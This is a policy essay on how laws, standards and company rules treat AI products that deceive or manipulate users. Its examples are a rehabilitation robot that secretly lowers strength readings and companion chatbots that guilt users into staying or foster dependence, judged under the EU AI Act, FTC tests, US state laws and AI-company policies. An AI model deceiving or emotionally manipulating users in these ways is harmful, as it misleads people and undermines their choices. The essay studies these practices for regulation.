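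Of the four, only public rules could bind a company against its own interest. Legislators could require an app to show its best estimate of travel time unless the driver had turned on padding, and they could forbid a companion from trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. They could also consider people other than the user, such as colleagues waiting for a late driver. But a rule treats different people alike, companies lobby over its wording, and products change faster than laws. In the United States, a rule about what a chatbot may say must also comply with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vladeck feared that some of the speech limits Calo considered would violate that protection.

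The user's informed preferences have the best claim to come first for both products, because she has to live with the results. But she can't defend them alone against a company that knows her weak points and controls what she sees. That is the strongest reason for public rules, and it suggests that the rules should protect her ability to choose instead of choosing for her. Experts can tell her and the legislators what late-night use does to people. Competition can then push companies to meet her preferences, as long as she can compare their products.

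### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein, who helped to make nudges popular with governments, now wants to recognise a right against manipulation. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) distinguishes a broad moral right from a much narrower legal one. The moral right would cover influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He thinks a law in those terms would be too vague and would forbid too much, so he would begin by banning the most egregious practices. He sees the worst of these as forms of theft, for example hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money and time.

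Sunstein's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025) compares this right with the right to privacy in 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed it without being clear about what it covered. He defines the worst cases of manipulation as those in which people are not clearly told that they are committing themselves to something and would not consent if they had full knowledge. He argues that companies should not bill people under terms they did not actively accept, unless it is clear that they would have agreed if asked.

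The narrow legal right would work well against a rehabilitation robot that tricks a recovered patient into renewing. It would probably still allow padded travel times, at least for drivers who would have agreed to them. It fits the companion less well. A lonely user who stays up because of a guilt-inducing farewell loses time, which Sunstein counts among the things manipulators steal, but the message doesn't hide any terms or commit her to anything. Unless legislators specifically banned such farewells, she would have only the moral right.

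His exception for people who would have agreed also needs care. It is modest when applied to a bill, because a customer can see the charge and dispute it, but a patient can't dispute a false reading she doesn't know about. For hidden deceptions, it would be safer to make the company show that nearly everyone agrees when asked by someone outside the company.

One could reply that strict honesty rules are also paternalistic. If people are the best judges of their own good, some will decide they want a product that misleads them. The late driver may want padded times, and a patient may want a robot that understates her strength. A law that forbids all such products takes away an option these people would have chosen, in order to protect them. Sunstein does not think honesty is always required. When doctors found that his father had an incurable brain tumour, his mother told his father that the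 tests had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong.

The reply is a good argument against an absolute ban but a much weaker one against a rule that companies must ask first, because people who want a deception could still agree to it. Such a rule protects people who would have refused, and stopping a company from doing something to a person against her wishes is not paternalistic. In its 1980 statement on unfair practices, the FTC similarly said that it acts against sellers who obstruct free choice, "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions".

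Asking users first can spoil a deception. If an app tells a driver that it always adds ten minutes to her estimated travel time, she may just subtract them. She could instead agree to let it add a random amount between zero and fifteen minutes, without telling her each day's figure. She could then never count on having time to spare, so the padding might still get her to leave on time. But she would no longer have a reliable travel time on the days when she needed one, so the app should show the true estimate whenever she asks.

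Permission of this kind is worth something only if the company can't manufacture it. The company should ask for it separately from the purchase, in wording not tailored to the individual, and ask again when an update changes the deception. Users must be able to withdraw permission without losing the rest of the product. If a care home is the buyer, the company should still ask the resident whenever she can understand the question. Some people who would have enjoyed a deception will go without it because they never answered. That is a loss, though a small one for most of them, and they can reverse it by changing a setting.

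## How laws and company rules rank these values

Most rules on AI products depend on how badly the deception hurt the user, whether it affected what they bought, or how old they are. Few depend on whether the user agreed to be deceived. The rules also differ on whether a benefit to the user excuses a false impression, and on who has to prove what.

### Two voluntary standards

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's robotics research, published five principles of robotics in 2011. According to the fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts, nobody should design them to exploit vulnerable users through deception, and their machine nature should be transparent. The principle doesn't mention deception that helps the user. The rehabilitation robot that under-reports force probably satisfies it, since the patient knows she is using a machine and the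 false reading is meant to help her. A robot that tricks a recovered patient into renewing her rental would violate it if she counts as vulnerable.

IEEE, the international body for electrical and electronic engineers, discusses benevolent deception in its guidance on systems that sense or express emotion. It accepts that such a system may deceive someone for that person's benefit, for example in elder care or search and rescue, but not for its own benefit. The designer must give a reasonable justification, and an outside authority such as a licensing body should certify that justification.

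This guidance puts the burden of proof on the designer before anyone has been deceived. Its ban on deception for the system's own benefit does not clearly cover deception that benefits the manufacturer financially, so a certifying body would have to ask about that separately. Both standards are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without penalty.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025. The first prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation and deception. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must be met:

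- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so she makes one that she would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

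The European Commission's guidelines on practices prohibited by the AI Act are not binding. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A simple rehabilitation robot may fall outside the Act, because a machine that subtracts 10 percent from every reading by a fixed rule is probably not an AI system in the legal sense. A machine that learns how much to subtract for each patient probably is one.

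The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so the prohibition can apply to a system even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. The system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they got better ratings from people. This reading covers the companion chatbot whose farewell no employee wrote. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm.

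The robot's low reading fits the Commission's description of a deceptive technique, which is false or misleading information that deceives people and influences their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. It also leaves the patient less informed than the Commission thinks she should be, because under the guidelines an informed decision requires knowing the risks and benefits of each option and how the system may affect one's behaviour. The prohibition also requires significant harm, and without that requirement many benevolent deceptions would be illegal.

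The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission treats bruises and temporary discomfort as minor, and serious injury as significant. For harm between these, an authority has to consider how severe it is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

### How the AI Act treats a benefit to the user

The Act has no general exception for deception that helps the user, but the Commission takes benefits into account when it assesses harm. For example, it allows a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The users may suffer some stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers this unavoidable and outweighed by the long-term benefit to their health. It also allows a system that sends unsuspecting people fake phishing messages to teach them about online fraud.

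The smoking example does not mention consent. Yet the Commission says the prohibition protects autonomy and dignity, and is meant to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This language is close to Kant's, but someone who accepted Kant's argument would object even to the smoking chatbot. Because of the harm condition, the Act in practice ranks welfare above choice, allowing a company to bypass a smoker's judgement if he ends up healthier.

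The Commission does mention consent in an example close to the rehabilitation robot. It says that subliminal techniques may be used in physical rehabilitation if the clinic follows medical standards and the law, which includes getting explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative. A clinic whose patients have agreed to some false readings could make a similar argument. Without that consent, a clinic couldn't rely on this example, but it could still argue that low readings do no significant harm.

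That second argument has limits. The guidelines describe a wellness chatbot that pushes people into excessive exercise without rest or water, until one has a heart attack. The prohibition applies if the company could reasonably have expected this and took no precautions, even though it only wanted its users to be healthy. A robot that made patients strain healing tendons would be a similar case if the injuries were serious enough.

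Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but an authority need not show that the system impaired an informed decision. Many rehabilitation patients have a disability, so this provision could apply to a robot that exploited their poor sense of their own strength to sell them months of useless training. The guidelines give the similar example of a therapeutic chatbot that persuades people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

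### Proving harm from a companion

National market surveillance authorities enforce these prohibitions, on their own initiative or after a complaint. They have to establish a plausible causal link from the technique to the person's behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm, but they do not have to prove intent or wait until someone is hurt. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for prohibition as high, and some of the conditions as highly subjective.

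The guidelines treat two companion chatbots differently, even though the two might look alike when they first go on sale. The first may be prohibited because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The second is designed to seem human so that users find it more engaging, but it is allowed because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

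Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up through long conversations. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood for months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. The guidelines partly address this by stating that psychological harm can accumulate and that authorities should consider cumulative effects. But a company is not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not reasonably have foreseen. If a lonely user's health gets worse over a year, the company could blame her divorce or her job, and an authority would struggle to separate those causes from the chatbot's effect.

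Krook also cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can increase people's trust in it. If so, the Act's separate requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine may not help this user much.

European consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority needs to show only that a misleading practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken, even if she suffers no significant harm. The directive therefore fits the case of the robot that tricks a recovered patient into renewing. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a distorting way, so the directive could also apply to a company that switched from false readings to true but one-sided information.

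### Emotional dependence in Europe and China

In May 2026 the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service. On 17 September the Commission proposed one for children, as part of the KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a system could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it.

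The proposal would shift the burden of proof to technology companies, which would have to show that their services are safe by design, as Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports. They would have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are small, keep monitoring them afterwards. Sharkey and Sharkey proposed much the same for robots in sensitive uses.

A company would struggle to say when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that the features that comfort a lonely teenager may be the same ones that create the risk. The proposal does not ban emotional engagement, so a company could still defend a comforting chatbot, but it would have to argue that the design is unlikely to cause dependency, not just that it gives comfort.

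Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention how companies train their models, even though training can make them constantly agreeable. This omission may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers a system's behaviour whatever its origin. A company whose model had learned clingy behaviour towards children would still have to stop it. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the proposal, so it is not law.

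China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to adults as well as children. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reports that AI tools may no longer "excessively cater to users", induce emotional dependence or damage people's real relationships. Companion chatbots must also undergo safety evaluations. The rules thus put users' welfare above their wishes, since even an adult who wants an addictive companion may not have one. Officials have a good deal of discretion over what counts as "excessively", so companies may avoid harmless warmth to be safe.

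### The Federal Trade Commission's two tests

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5, but the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or people who are ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

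To establish that a practice is *unfair*, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

A benefit to the user can therefore excuse a practice under the unfairness test, but not under the deception test. A rehabilitation robot that lowered its readings only to speed recovery would still be deceptive, because a reasonable patient would believe the readings and the FTC presumes that health claims are material. The FTC would probably not spend its limited resources on such a case, but it would have a much better reason to pursue the company if the readings also led patients to renew.

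The FTC would have more difficulty acting against the companion. If a company advertised that its chatbot truly loved its users, the agency could ask for evidence. But "You're just going to leave?" makes no factual claim, so the agency would probably have to use the unfairness test. Its 1980 statement on unfairness says that emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A user can also avoid a minute's delay by closing the app. The FTC could argue that tiny losses to millions of people add up to a substantial injury, or that someone who has grown dependent on the companion can't reasonably avoid those losses, but it would need evidence for either claim.

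### State laws on companion chatbots

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

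All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards designed to maximise use. These design restrictions do not cover adults, so adults have little protection from a chatbot that tries to make them feel guilty for saying goodbye, which a notice does not prevent.

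Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals. A chatbot would break such a rule even if it called itself a therapist to get a depressed user to take its good advice. Washington goes further than most and requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human.

The laws set different burdens of proof. Where a law requires "reasonable measures", the state must show that the company did too little. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors an AI companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions. Precautions would help the company only if they made those interactions too unlikely to be reasonably foreseeable.

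These laws cover conversation, so they don't apply to a rehabilitation robot that only displays a number. Such a robot could show a patient false readings of her strength every day without violating them, even though a chatbot would be legally required to remind her that it is not human.

### New York's ban on simulated emotion for minors

New York passed a second, much stricter law in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, as reported by Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers most chatbots that respond to users in a continuing, adaptive way, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. It lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Chatbots may not do any of the following with minors:

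- suggest that they are human, alive or experiencing human emotions;
- imply that they have a personal relationship with the user;
- make emotional appeals or offer personal opinions;
- flatter the user;
- use health or personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The list also includes encouraging self-harm or secrecy, and sexually explicit material. The law also forbids deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature". In effect, New York has settled the dispute between Turkle and Danaher for legal purposes, at least for children, because a company can't defend its chatbot's affection by arguing that the chatbot behaves in every way as though it cared.

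A benefit to the child is no excuse either. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it replies, "I will miss you if you die." The reply claims an emotion and makes an emotional appeal, so it appears to be illegal even if it keeps her alive. But the chatbot can still give her an honest reply, such as the number of a crisis line.

The rule on memory is harder to defend. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. The European proposal avoids this problem by making an exception for safety. New York's rule could also affect a rehabilitation robot that talked to its patients. The robot might not be allowed to mention what a 15-year-old had told it about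 her pain the day before, even if its account was accurate.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The attorney general has to show that the company provided a prohibited feature, but not that the feature harmed anyone or that the company meant to deceive. The company must use an approved method to establish that a user is an adult before offering her these features, and her word alone isn't enough. Every user therefore gets the child's version until the company has checked her age.

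The definition in New York's law refers to what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction, so a single compliment might count as a violation. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law is vague enough to raise free-speech concerns and could restrict tutoring tools. By contrast, California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, generally asks for reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits. A careful company would find California's approach easier to comply with, but New York's makes it harder for a company to excuse a manipulative chatbot by citing its compliance records.

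### Company rules on white lies and reliance

Leading AI companies' published rules are stricter about small, kind deceptions than most laws are. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it interacts with, and explicitly includes white lies and true statements chosen to create a false impression. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models, by default, not to mislead users by making false statements or by withholding information that would change users' decisions.

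Neither company makes an exception for lies that would benefit the user. If a patient asked Claude how hard she had pushed, it could encourage her or suggest that she stop looking at the numbers, but it should not tell her 18 newtons when the answer was 20. She could still set up a game in which some of the answers were false, because Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and does not count playing a part at the user's request as lying.

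That distinction makes sense for a story but is less reliable for a companion. A user might ask a chatbot to play her boyfriend in January and, by December, take what it says as sincere. A company that looked only at her original request would miss the change.

On manipulation, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The robot's secret low reading would do badly on this test, as it did on Kant's publicity test. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own, including through psychological manipulation.

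The companies differ somewhat on reliance. Anthropic asks whether a person would, on reflection, endorse her reliance, and wants Claude to give emotional support while helping people find other sources of it. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages isolation and emotional reliance. A woman might stop seeing her friends but say, after careful thought, that her evenings with a chatbot are the best part of her life. Her answer would carry some weight under Anthropic's test, whereas OpenAI's section applies more directly to her loss of friends.

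These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. Each company also decides whether it has broken its own rules, and users have few ways to check. Publishing the rules still creates some legal risk, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

### Two products under the main rules

The table applies the rules to two versions of the rehabilitation robot, one that secretly lowers its readings to speed recovery and one that does so to win renewals. It also covers a companion that makes users feel guilty for saying goodnight. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules, and no court or regulator has decided these cases.

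| Rule | Robot lowers readings for recovery | Robot lowers readings for renewals | Companion and an adult | Companion and a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE guidance | Allowed if an outside authority certifies the reasons | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed unless serious injury is likely | Prohibited only if the losses are significant | Allowed unless serious harm is likely | The same, but harm to a child counts as significant sooner |
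| FTC tests | Probably deceptive | Deceptive | Probably allowed | Uncertain |
| New York's law for minors | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed after an age check | Prohibited |
| Proposed KIDS Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if minors can use the service | Prohibited if likely to create dependency |
| Anthropic's constitution, if the product ran on Claude | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

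The IEEE guidance and the AI Act leave the most room for benevolent deception. IEEE wants someone to approve the deception in advance, while the Act lets a company go ahead unless serious harm is likely. Under the Act, a company that wrongly believed its low readings worked could keep using them for years without producing any evidence, as long as nobody got badly hurt.

The FTC's deception test and the companies' rules give honesty more weight, and neither allows a good result to make up for a false statement. New York puts the protection of children above almost everything else, including some things that would help them. Most of these rules treat a notice as enough for adults.

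None of the laws fully resolves the case of the robot that lowers its readings both to help the patient and to win renewals. Showing her the true figures before each payment would remove most of the objection under consumer law. But the robot would still have misled her about her own strength for months, and in Europe the company might not have needed her permission.
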